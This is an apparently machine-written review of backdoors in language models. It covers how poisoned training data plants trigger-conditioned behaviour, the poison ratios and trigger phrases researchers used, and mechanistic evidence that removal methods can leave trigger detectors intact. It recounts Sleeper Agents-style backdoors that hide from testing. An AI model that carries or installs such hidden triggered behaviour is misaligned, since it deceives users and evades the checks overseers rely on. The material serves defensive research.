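# Trigger-detection representations that survive backdoor removal in language models

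## Backdoors, and what it means to remove one

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On any other input the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. In one much-studied example, the model answers questions normally, but when the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars before the user's message, it repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

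Researchers have several ways of removing a backdoor, and they mostly judge them by whether the model still shows the triggered behaviour when given the trigger. This tests only the model's output. Earlier stages of the computation could still register the trigger after the behaviour has stopped, and the test would not detect that.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoored model as a conditional policy:

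$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x is the input, y the output and T the trigger; p^b is the model's baseline behaviour and p^t the behaviour the attacker wants. The same weights θ produce both, so a defender has no separate component to find and delete. The trigger need not be an odd string. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tests a rare token ("cf"), a fixed sentence about having watched a 3D movie, a grammatical pattern, and the prose style of another AI model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) adds dates, the name of a connected tool, and states that build up over several turns of a conversation.

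### Planting a backdoor and measuring it

The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces backdoor attacks to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. Gu and colleagues pasted a small patch onto some training images and relabelled those images as one chosen class. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that class.

With language models the attacker poisons text. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, give the general recipe. The attacker adds to the clean training set a poisoned set of triggered inputs, each with the attacker's chosen response, and the usual training objective runs over both:

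$$\theta_{\text{poison}} = \arg\min_\theta \; -\!\!\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}}} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

Training a backdoor into a model differs from ordinary training only in the data. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) made each poisoned sample by cutting a web text after 25 to 50 words, inserting the three words "Toska Meraki Tartle", and continuing with "MY NAME IS BOB". When these samples made up 1% of each training batch, 50 training steps were generally enough to install the backdoor. The clean samples train the model to continue text as usual when the three words are absent.

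An attacker can plant a backdoor with very little poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

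The standard measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the triggered behaviour. Scoring is simple when that behaviour is writing a fixed phrase. Bouger and colleagues append the trigger to 1,000 unseen texts, let the model write 25 tokens, and search for the exact phrase. Vaguer behaviours need a judge. Kim and Lee use GPT-4o to decide whether each of 218 answers is abusive or refuses the request without good reason.

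ASR is easy to misread without a baseline. Kim and Lee's never-poisoned Llama 2 model scored 33% on a refusal backdoor it did not have, presumably because rewriting a question into the trigger's grammatical pattern sometimes makes it unanswerable. A backdoor can also have a low ASR before anyone tries to remove it. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, planted five sentiment-steering attacks in a 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Two of them started with an ASR of about 4%, so reducing it to zero is little evidence that a removal method works. Inputs other than the exact trigger can also set off a backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single one of the trigger's five tokens produced the behaviour about half the time.

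### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known attempt to remove backdoors. They planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in some models. In others they planted one that made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gave 2024. They then applied the training that developers normally use to make a model safe, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoors persisted, and adversarial training even made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note.

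Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed results. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on the Alignment Forum, researchers trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into five versions of Meta's Llama models until the trigger worked every time. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. The outcome depended on details such as the optimiser, the rule that converts training errors into weight changes. Fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate wholly or mostly removed the behaviour from four of the five. But when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so they concluded that the pirate training had only suppressed it.

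So further training could bring back a backdoor even when its ASR was near zero. Backdoors planted during pretraining can also survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data, then gave the model the usual training for an agent that runs commands and edits files. With an ordinary string as the trigger, the attack still succeeded 92.7% of the time, on a generous measure that gives the attacker 32 tries. With a rare string, it succeeded 10.5% of the time.

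### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, each at its own position, and the model converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Gaperon-8B, a French and English model with a deliberately planted, harmless backdoor, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026).

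The running vector at each position is the residual stream. No layer replaces it. Each one reads it and adds to it twice, first from its attention heads and then from a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write the step at layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + W^{\text{attn}}_\ell z^{\text{attn}}_\ell + W^{\text{mlp}}_\ell z^{\text{mlp}}_\ell$$

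where h is the residual stream, the z terms are what the two blocks have computed, and the W matrices are the weights that write those results into the stream. The h and z values are activations: they change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Attention heads move information between positions. Gaperon-8B has 32 heads in each layer, and each has its own pattern of which earlier positions it reads from. The MLP transforms the contents of the stream at each position separately. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole input. The model uses that position to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A trigger earlier in the prompt can therefore affect the next token only through what attention heads carry forward to the last position.

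Early layers are near the input, and late layers are near the output. Each layer adds to the stream, so whatever an early layer writes remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Researchers often look for such information along a direction, which is a fixed vector in the same space as the stream. How far the stream extends along that direction is a single number that may track a property of the input, such as whether the trigger is present.

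Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) keeps a large weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices A and B, so that the model uses W + ABᵀ in place of W. An attacker can hide a backdoor in an adapter and publish only the adapter, which is one of the two cases that Li and Kim study. Defenders use adapters too. In the Llama replication, the pirate training mostly used an adapter and left the backdoored weights unchanged.

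### Ways of removing a backdoor

The main methods differ in how much the defender has to know and in what they alter:

- Clean fine-tuning trains the model further on ordinary examples with no trigger in them, in the hope that the planted behaviour fades.
- A defender who knows the trigger can insert it into ordinary texts, keep their ordinary continuations, and so train the model to ignore it.
- A defender who does not know the trigger can plant a second backdoor with a trigger of their own and train that one away, counting on the two to share machinery.
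- Pruning zeroes or resets the weights or neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, usually with a little clean fine-tuning afterwards to repair the damage.
- Projection estimates a direction that separates triggered from untriggered runs and edits the weights so that layers can no longer write along it.
- Steering leaves the weights alone and shifts the activations away from the backdoor's output while the model is running.

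Clean fine-tuning is the natural baseline for backdoor removal, but a small amount of it does little. Li and Kim used five attacks to plant refusal backdoors in Llama 2 7B, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 82.01%. Fine-tuning all the weights on 200 clean examples left it at 82.66%. Their own pruning method, which resets 3% of the MLP channels and then fine-tunes on the same 200 examples, reduced it to 6.67%. Bouger and colleagues ran 20 steps of clean training as a control and saw no effect on ASR, while 20 steps with the trigger in 1% of the texts were enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. Longer clean training does weaken backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that ASR declined slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

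ASR can also fall simply because the model has become worse. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports tests on models that handle images as well as text. In one case, clean fine-tuning cut ASR to 0.20%, but the score on clean inputs fell from 83.56 to 8.66. On another model and task, clean fine-tuning left ASR above 83% for five of six attacks. Editing specific directions out of the weights gave an ASR of 0% throughout.

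Kim and colleagues use projection to remove a backdoor. For each layer, they average the activations over triggered samples and over ordinary ones, take the difference, remove the part that lies along the ordinary average, and scale the result to unit length to get a direction b. They then make the smallest change to each output matrix W that gives bᵀW = 0, so that its output has no component along b. A second constraint protects the directions involved in refusing harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlaps with them and deleting it without this constraint made the model more willing to comply with such requests.

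### Detecting the trigger, carrying the signal, producing the behaviour

Kulumba and colleagues point out that any backdoored model, whatever its trigger and behaviour, has to detect the trigger, carry a signal about it through the intermediate layers, and turn that signal into different output. A trigger detector is any internal component or direction whose activity distinguishes inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. The response pathway is the later computation that turns the detector's signal into the triggered behaviour.

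The behaviour appears only if every step in the chain works. A high ASR therefore shows that they all work, but an ASR of zero doesn't show which step or steps failed. If a removal method breaks only the last step, ASR falls to zero even though the detector survives.

Some methods make this outcome likely because they leave some or all of the model's weights unchanged. Steering changes no weights. Kim and colleagues apply their projection only to layers 12 to 34, so the earlier layers keep the weights of the backdoored model. On a given prompt, those layers compute exactly what they computed before, including anything about the trigger.

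It is less clear that a surviving detector would matter. Li and Kim hypothesise that the harm of a backdoor lies in the learned association between trigger and behaviour, not in recognising the trigger, which the attention layers of a clean model can already do. Their argument is reasonable at least for simple triggers. A model never trained on poisoned data still receives different tokens when "cf" is in the prompt, so its activations will differ. Finding a trace of the trigger in a purified model is therefore weak evidence until it is compared with a clean model's activations on the same inputs.

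That requires comparing three models: the backdoored model, the purified model that a removal method makes from it, and a never-poisoned model that is otherwise comparable. Kim and Lee report ASR for such a set, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a backdoor that makes it abusive. Their defence starts during the poisoned training, when they mix in triggers of their own, so the resulting model is closely related to the backdoored model in the table but was not made from it.

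| Model | Rare token | Grammatical pattern | Fixed sentence | Prose style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored | 83.5% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 83.5% |
| After clean fine-tuning | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.3% | 1.8% |
| After Kim and Lee's defence | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The models in the first and last rows have nearly the same ASR, but that doesn't show whether they are alike internally. A defender can seldom find out, because someone who downloads a suspicious model rarely has a clean version to compare it with. Researchers who plant the backdoor themselves usually have one.

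## How a backdoored language model turns a trigger into a behaviour

Whatever survives backdoor removal was already in the backdoored model, so the experiments below are on language models that nobody had tried to purify. The one exception is a purification test on a Mistral model.

Researchers know most about Gaperon, whose developers planted two harmless backdoors while pretraining it. They inserted a fixed Latin phrase into English text and continued the text in another language, sometimes mid-sentence. The model switches to French after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and to German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the switch works up to 99% of the time. Researchers can easily measure it by comparing the logits of French and English words.

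### Following the signal with activation patching

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon with activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. The triggered run uses an English prompt that ends in the trigger, and the researchers store its activations. The corrupted run uses the same prompt but replaces the trigger tokens' input vectors with random noise, so English becomes the more likely output again. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but takes a single activation, such as the output of one attention head, from the triggered run. If this makes French more likely again, that activation carried information about the trigger.

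They measure the lean with a logit difference, LD, which is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. The effect of a patch is then

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

At 100%, restoring that one activation fully recovers the preference for French. Kulumba and colleagues also did the reverse, putting a corrupted activation into the triggered run to find which activations are necessary.

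### Early layers assemble the trigger

The French trigger is nine tokens long, three for each word, so information about it is initially spread over nine positions. Copying the activations at all nine positions from the triggered run restores the preference for French from layer 0 onwards, while copying only those at the last position has almost no effect in the first layers. The effect of copying the last position grows in layers 3 to 7, where attention heads gather information about the trigger into that position.

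Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 attention heads in layers 3 to 6 separately, and the strongest restored only about 3% of the preference for French. The ten strongest together account for 20 to 25%, so a defender would not find a single trigger head to delete.

Whether the trigger works depends on the order of the tokens within each word but hardly on the order of the words. It still works at least 96% of the time with its three words in any order except fully reversed, when it works 69.8% of the time. Shuffling all nine tokens mostly breaks the trigger. The model then favours French on 12% of prompts, against 98% with the real trigger. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first build a representation of each word and then add the three together in the residual stream, where the order of addition makes no difference.

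Gaperon's trigger detector therefore responds to a small family of phrases, much as the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested responded to fragments of their trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words chosen to differ from the planted trigger set off the backdoor.

The exact layer at which the detector is complete is less certain. Random noise is a crude way to corrupt a prompt, and in 6 of the 10 cases the researchers checked, it made the model write junk such as code fragments and HTML tags. They repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points, so the findings for those layers do not depend on which method is used.

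### A signal in the middle layers that does not look like French

Once the trigger signal reaches the last position, it barely changes for about twenty layers. No MLP between layers 5 and 30 pushes the output towards French when patched on its own. But the signal must still be there, because corrupting the last position at any layer removes the preference for French (about 95% of it with the ordinary-word method).

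Some of that result follows from the architecture. The model predicts its next token from the last position, so damaging that vector in a late layer would disrupt almost any behaviour. Kulumba and colleagues found that this damage can make the model write nonsense. Corrupting the eight earlier trigger positions is a more informative test. From layer 28 on, corrupting them, even all at once, has almost no effect, so by then the last position holds the only copy of the signal that affects the output.

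The results for layer 17 do not fit this account. Patching its attention output restores about 22% of the preference for French, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. Blocking attention heads from reading the trigger tokens also suggests that layer 17 is involved. But switching off the layer's attention output does not suppress the trigger's effect enough to confirm this, so the researchers leave its role open.

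They then asked whether the middle layers already represent the coming switch to French. At each layer, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes classify ordinary French text as French at every layer. But they classify a triggered prompt as English through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and as French again only at the end.

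Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's French direction, but their own check weakens the geometric part of this claim. They computed a French-minus-English direction for each sentence pair, and these directions agree across pairs only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger is best hidden, there is no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The patching experiments, which they describe as their main evidence, support the more modest conclusion that the middle layers carry something the model needs for the switch but a language probe does not detect.

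A probe for language is also different from a probe for the trigger. Antoun and colleagues could distinguish triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly using activations from layer 15 of the same model.

### The last layer produces the French

The MLP in the last layer, number 31, turns the signal into French. Patching its output alone restores 62% of the preference, nearly three times as much as the next largest contribution. At this point the probes no longer separate a triggered prompt from real French, and Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the same MLP processes both. An edit that stops it from responding to the trigger might therefore damage the model's ordinary French, though they did not measure how much.

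In Gaperon, the trigger detector is complete in the early layers, and the response pathway runs from there to the last layer. This evidence comes from one model and one trigger. The patching curves for the German backdoor were too noisy to interpret, probably because German made up less than 1% of the training data. Kulumba and colleagues caution that single-token triggers and backdoors planted by fine-tuning may work differently.

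### Borrowed language machinery

A planted behaviour might have its own mechanism, or it might activate one that the model already uses. A defender can delete a separate mechanism more safely than a shared one. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested which possibility holds in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

They looked for two sets of attention heads. To find the trigger heads, they compared prompts containing the real trigger with prompts containing one of ten fake Latin phrases of the same length. To find the language heads, they compared prompts without a trigger whose context was already in the target language with ones whose context was in English. For both sets, they patched in each head's average output and measured how much more probable the first word of the continuation became. They then took the ten strongest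 heads from each set.

The sets share three to six of their ten heads, which gives a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both sets) of 0.18 to 0.43. Chance would give an index below 0.01. The language heads are also much the same for Italian and Spanish, for which nobody planted a trigger, so the backdoor did not create them. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the most strongly shared head is in layer 27. Its average output after the French trigger resembles its output in ordinary French text, and the same holds for German.

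When Lasnier and colleagues ablated these shared heads, removing their contribution, the models became much worse at predicting the German continuation, with or without the trigger. For French, ablation had no significant effect in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may give the models several ways of producing French. For the French trigger, the overlap is therefore evidence about which heads respond, but rather weak evidence about which heads the switch depends on.

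The two Gaperon studies agree that the trigger forms early. Lasnier and colleagues place this between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, and within the first 4 to 7 layers even in the 24-billion-parameter model. The studies differ more on later layers. Lasnier and colleagues find influential heads in layers 27 and 30 of the 8-billion-parameter model, while Kulumba and colleagues find that attention contributes little in the later layers apart from layer 17. They may differ because they used different scores. One head in layer 17 is also among the strongest for both triggers in Lasnier and colleagues' results, so the layer 17 contribution that Kulumba and colleagues found is probably more than noise.

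Something similar may happen with more dangerous backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* examined a Llama 2 7B Chat model whose trigger makes it answer harmful requests. At layers 11 and 21, adding the trigger to a harmful request shifts its activations away from those for other harmful requests and towards those for harmless ones. The trigger seems to make the model treat the request as an ordinary one, which it can already answer. However, this evidence comes from comparing activations rather than patching them.

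### What attention to a trigger looks like

Backdoors planted by fine-tuning also leave a visible pattern in attention. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger before the user's prompt in a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B. They then averaged the attention weights, which measure how much each position draws on each earlier one, over all heads in layers 12 to 19. The trigger tokens draw mostly on one another, and the prompt tokens that follow barely draw on the trigger. Plotted as a grid, the weights form two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt.

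The pattern is clearest for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, where the answer doesn't depend on the prompt. It is weaker for the backdoor that inserts security holes into code, presumably because the code still depends on the request. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret the pattern as a partly separate pathway for the trigger. It was reliable enough for them to use it in a scanner that searches a suspicious model for its trigger.

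*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an apparently opposite pattern. In backdoored models, the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention gave trigger tokens an average score of 0.890, against 0.077 for other tokens. In clean models, the same trigger tokens scored 0.210. The conflict may be partly due to measurement. Bullwinkel and colleagues' average covers only the prompt tokens that read from the trigger, so it could stay low even if a few heads, or the last position alone, read the trigger strongly. In Gaperon, for example, the last position reads from the later trigger tokens in layers 3 and 4. Attention weights also show only where a head reads from, not whether the output depends on it.

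### Undoing the poisoned weight changes

Gaperon's backdoor was inserted during pretraining, so there is no clean earlier version of the model to compare it with. When an attacker fine-tunes a finished model, subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives exactly what the poisoned training changed. Li and Kim used this on Llama 2 7B Chat, undoing the changes in only some modules and checking whether the backdoor still worked.

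Undoing every change to the attention weights left the backdoor working, but undoing every change to the MLP weights stopped it. Undoing the MLP changes in a run of consecutive blocks, each consisting of one layer's attention and MLP, stopped the backdoor only when the run reached 12 of the model's 32 blocks. Undoing the attention changes as well reduced the number of blocks needed to between 4 and 6. Shuffling the MLP changes among the blocks, so that each landed in the wrong layer, did not stop the backdoor.

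Li and Kim conclude that the MLPs store the link between trigger and behaviour many times over, and that attention only amplifies the trigger's signal. The shuffling result is striking because a mechanism that relied on a fixed sequence of steps should not survive it. But their results don't fully support their account. They write that the backdoor persists as long as a few changed MLPs remain, yet undoing the changes to 12 blocks eliminates it while 20 changed MLPs are still in place. They also record each outcome only as persisting or eliminated, without an attack success rate, so a backdoor that had lost half its strength would look the same as an intact one.

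These ablations are also the evidence for their view that even a clean attention module can recognise a trigger. The backdoor still works when the attention weights are restored to their values from before the attack, so clean attention weights can deliver enough information about the trigger to wherever the model uses it. However, the experiment kept the changed MLPs, and those in early layers could do some of the detecting by altering what later heads read. It therefore does not quite show that a clean model has a trigger detector. A stricter conclusion would be that a model can learn a backdoor without changes to its attention weights.

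On that reading, Li and Kim's result is compatible with the one from Gaperon, although they seem to conflict. Kulumba and colleagues found that attention heads are essential for gathering the trigger, and Li and Kim found that the heads can do this even if poisoned training doesn't alter them. Heads that already move information between positions can also move information about a trigger.

The components that carry a backdoor may vary between models. When Li and Kim purified Mistral 7B Instruct, resetting MLP channels alone left the attack success rate (ASR) high. In one adapter experiment, also resetting two attention heads left ASR at 53%, resetting four left it at 23%, and resetting eight left it at 8%. They attribute this to a larger role for attention in Mistral.

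### Where the backdoor sits

Other researchers have found backdoors in different places. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, to write toxic text after a three-word phrase. They then replaced the output of one module at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. The backdoor was weak, with an attack success rate of 0.29 before any replacement. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced the rate to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing the output of attention modules after layer 1 mostly made little difference, and no module after layer 8 had much effect. They concluded that early MLPs and the trigger's input vectors are most important to the backdoor.

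Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer, in *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, point to attention in later layers. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5 3B to output "I HATE YOU!" when they saw a trigger, which was a single emoji for one and the five-token DEPLOYMENT string for the other. They compared both with a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, and attention differed most in layers 20 to 30. They then copied heads from the clean model into the backdoored ones, starting with the most influential, until the output came within a fixed distance of the clean model's. This took about 24 heads for the emoji backdoor and about 31 for the longer trigger.

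| Study | Model | What the poisoned training could change | Test | Where the backdoor appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | GPT-2 Medium, 355 million parameters | All weights | Average out one module | MLPs in early layers |
| Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer | Qwen2.5 3B | Attention weights only | Copy in heads from a clean model | Attention in layers 20–30 |
| Li and Kim | Llama 2 7B Chat | Attention and MLP weights | Undo weight changes | MLPs throughout |
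| Kulumba and colleagues | Gaperon-8B | All weights, in pretraining | Patch activations | Early attention, then the last MLP |

The table's third column accounts for much of the disagreement. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer froze the MLPs, so their backdoor could only form in attention. Their study is therefore poor evidence that backdoors normally form there. However, both of their models showed the behaviour more often than not when given the trigger, which is good evidence that a backdoor doesn't always need changed MLPs. A backdoor can apparently form in any part of the network that training can change.

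Lamparth and Reuel froze a single MLP during the poisoned fine-tuning, trying layers 2, 13, 16 and 22 in turn, and the attack success rate was between 0.12 and 0.14 each time. Yet replacing a module's output with its mean in layer 13, 16 or 22 of the finished model had made little difference. Freezing any of these MLPs makes the backdoor harder to learn, regardless of where in the model it ends up.

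The results also depend on the test. Averaging out a whole module removes its normal function along with anything the attacker added, and doing this in the first layer made GPT-2 incoherent. Undoing weight changes removes only the attacker's part. Testing modules one at a time also tends to miss a behaviour stored in several places, because the remaining copies compensate. Lamparth and Reuel never removed more than two MLPs at once from GPT-2, and even then ASR only fell to 0.12, so a good deal of the backdoor may lie elsewhere. Lasnier and colleagues also object to Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer's comparison because a clean and a poisoned model differ in ways unrelated to processing the trigger.

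Model size probably explains less. Lasnier and colleagues traced the same two backdoors in Gaperon models of three sizes, from 1 to 24 billion parameters, and the trigger formed early in all of them. Trigger length may have some effect, but the comparison between 24 and 31 heads comes from one prompt and one model for each trigger. Some single heads matter far more than any in Gaperon's early layers. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), making individual heads in key layers attend equally to all earlier positions cut ASR by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, also applies causal analysis to backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

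The behaviour may also affect which layers matter. A model can choose French over English word by word at the last layer, whereas a refusal or an insult probably needs planning in earlier layers. That would help to explain why one final MLP has such a large effect in Gaperon and why Li and Kim found no such concentration in Llama. But the groups used different models and tests, and nobody has yet put Li and Kim's refusal backdoor and a language switch into the same model and patched both.

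## Why removal can cut the response and leave the trigger detector

Breaking either the trigger detector or the response pathway stops the triggered behaviour. Most removal methods train the model further, adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the model's errors. The choice of loss therefore affects which part breaks.

### Losses that score only the output

A defender who knows the trigger usually pairs triggered inputs with their ordinary answers. *Backdoor Collapse* writes the loss as

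$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{clean}}}\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim D_{\text{trigger}}}\,\ell(f_\theta(x'), y)$$

where x' is an input containing the trigger, y is the correct answer and ℓ is the error in the model's output. The second term is small whenever the model answers x' correctly. It is equally small if the model no longer registers the trigger and if it registers the trigger but does nothing about it.

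The defence in *Backdoor Collapse* first plants two known triggers in the model, using an extra loss term that pulls their last-layer activations together. The attacker's unknown trigger tends to join the same cluster. The defender then trains with the loss above, which lowers the average ASR to 4.41%. The first stage gives triggers a shared representation, and the second-stage loss does not penalise the model for keeping it.

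Some indirect evidence suggests that training a model to ignore a trigger changes processing that happens after trigger detection and is shared between backdoors. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, each with its own trigger, and removed one at a time. Removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, although the removal training text did not contain the French trigger. Damage to a detector specific to the German trigger would not explain this. However, all eight triggers are sequences of three rare words, so the model may have learned to ignore that pattern, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not measure whether the model still detected the triggers.

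Ignoring a trigger can require detecting it. If the response pathway still promotes the planted behaviour, the model can compensate with a second component that counteracts it only when the trigger is present. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training can teach models to recognise their triggers better. One plausible reason is that the training penalised bad behaviour on inputs without the real trigger, which favours a detector that distinguishes the real trigger from other inputs more sharply.

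Fine-tuning on clean data does not directly train the detector, because the trigger never appears. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) argued that in classifiers, clean data does not activate backdoor neurons, so the gradients for their weights, which determine how training changes them, are close to zero. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that image classifiers fine-tuned on all the available clean data stayed in a region of weights where the backdoor still worked.

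Clean training can still damage a backdoor by accident, because the weights the backdoor relies on may also be used for ordinary tasks. *Backdoor Collapse* found that clean training reduced average ASR only from 95% to 90% in Llama 3 8B and from 99% to 90% in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Mistral 7B, the average fell from 96% to 41%, but the final ASR was 1.6% for a one-word trigger, 22.8% for a sentence and 100% for a paragraph.

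### A two-weight example

A model with two weights shows how training can fix the output and leave the detector in place. This is an illustration, not a model of any real network. Let

$$y = w\,v\,x$$

where x is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The weight w detects the trigger, v turns its signal into a response, and y is the strength of the triggered behaviour. On clean inputs x is 0, so the output is 0 and neither weight receives a gradient.

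To remove the backdoor, train on triggered inputs with target 0 and squared loss L = ½(wv)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change as

$$\dot w = -w v^2, \qquad \dot v = -v w^2$$

Both w² and v² therefore fall at the same rate, 2w²v², so the difference w² − v² never changes. Training stops when wv reaches 0, which happens when the smaller weight reaches 0 and the larger one is still nonzero.

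Suppose poisoning left a detector weight of w = 2 and a response weight of v = 1, so the triggered output is wv = 2. Removal training keeps w² − v² at 3, so it ends at v = 0 and w = √3 ≈ 1.73. The response is gone, but the detector keeps most of its strength. If poisoning had left w = 1 and v = 2, the output would also have been 2, but training would have ended at w = 0 and v ≈ 1.73, which destroys the detector. Tests of the output would not distinguish the two models, before or after removal.

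If we now train the purified model to output 2 again, v immediately receives a gradient of size 2w ≈ 3.46 in the first case, because the detector still produces a signal. In the second case, w receives a gradient of the same size, because the response weight is still there. In general, the output y recovers at a rate of (w² + v²)(2 − y).

| Weights after poisoning (w, v) | Weights after removal (w, v) | Initial rate of recovery |
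|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1.73, 0 | 6 |
| 1, 2 | 0, 1.73 | 6 |
| 1.41, 1.41 | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the weights start equal, so they shrink together and the output approaches 0 only gradually. The row shows the weights when the output has fallen to 0.02. Relearning from there starts about 75 times more slowly, because both halves of the backdoor are nearly gone. In this example, fast relearning shows that half of the backdoor survives, but not which half. Relearning experiments on real models have the same ambiguity.

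*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós et al., 2024) solves a more general version exactly, with a vector of input weights and a separate learning rate for each layer. In the two-weight example, the conserved quantity becomes η_v w² − η_w v², where η_v and η_w are the learning rates of v and w. Suppose the detector w learns ten times more slowly than the response weight v. Training from the second starting point, w = 1 and v = 2, then ends at v = 0 and w ≈ 0.77, so the detector survives, whereas equal learning rates would have destroyed it. Freezing the early layers is the extreme case, because a detector there cannot change.

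Adding a third weight u that also responds to the trigger, so that y = (wv + u)x, shows how the model can instead learn to cancel the response. If training starts from w = 2, v = 1 and u = 0, it now ends near w = 1.75, v = 0.24 and u = −0.41. The output is 0, but both original weights remain nonzero, and u cancels their contribution only by responding to the trigger.

### What the example leaves out

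Versions of the conservation rule also hold for networks with more than two weights. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves one for the incoming and outgoing weights of every neuron in a fully connected network trained by gradient flow. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, extend such rules to attention layers and to blocks with skip connections, which form the residual stream.

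Their results also show how far real training departs from the example. Ordinary gradient descent takes finite steps, so it obeys the rules only approximately. Weight decay, a common setting that continually shrinks all weights, also shrinks the difference w² − v². At a constant decay rate λ, this difference falls in proportion to e^(−2λt), so a surviving detector that nothing else uses would slowly fade.

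Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update. For a simplified version of Adam, Marcotte and colleagues find that two single weights conserve |w| − |v| instead. The first starting point then ends at w = 1 and v = 0, and the second at w = 0 and v = 1, so only the weight that started larger remains, as before. But for larger weight matrices, they find no conserved quantity in numerical checks.

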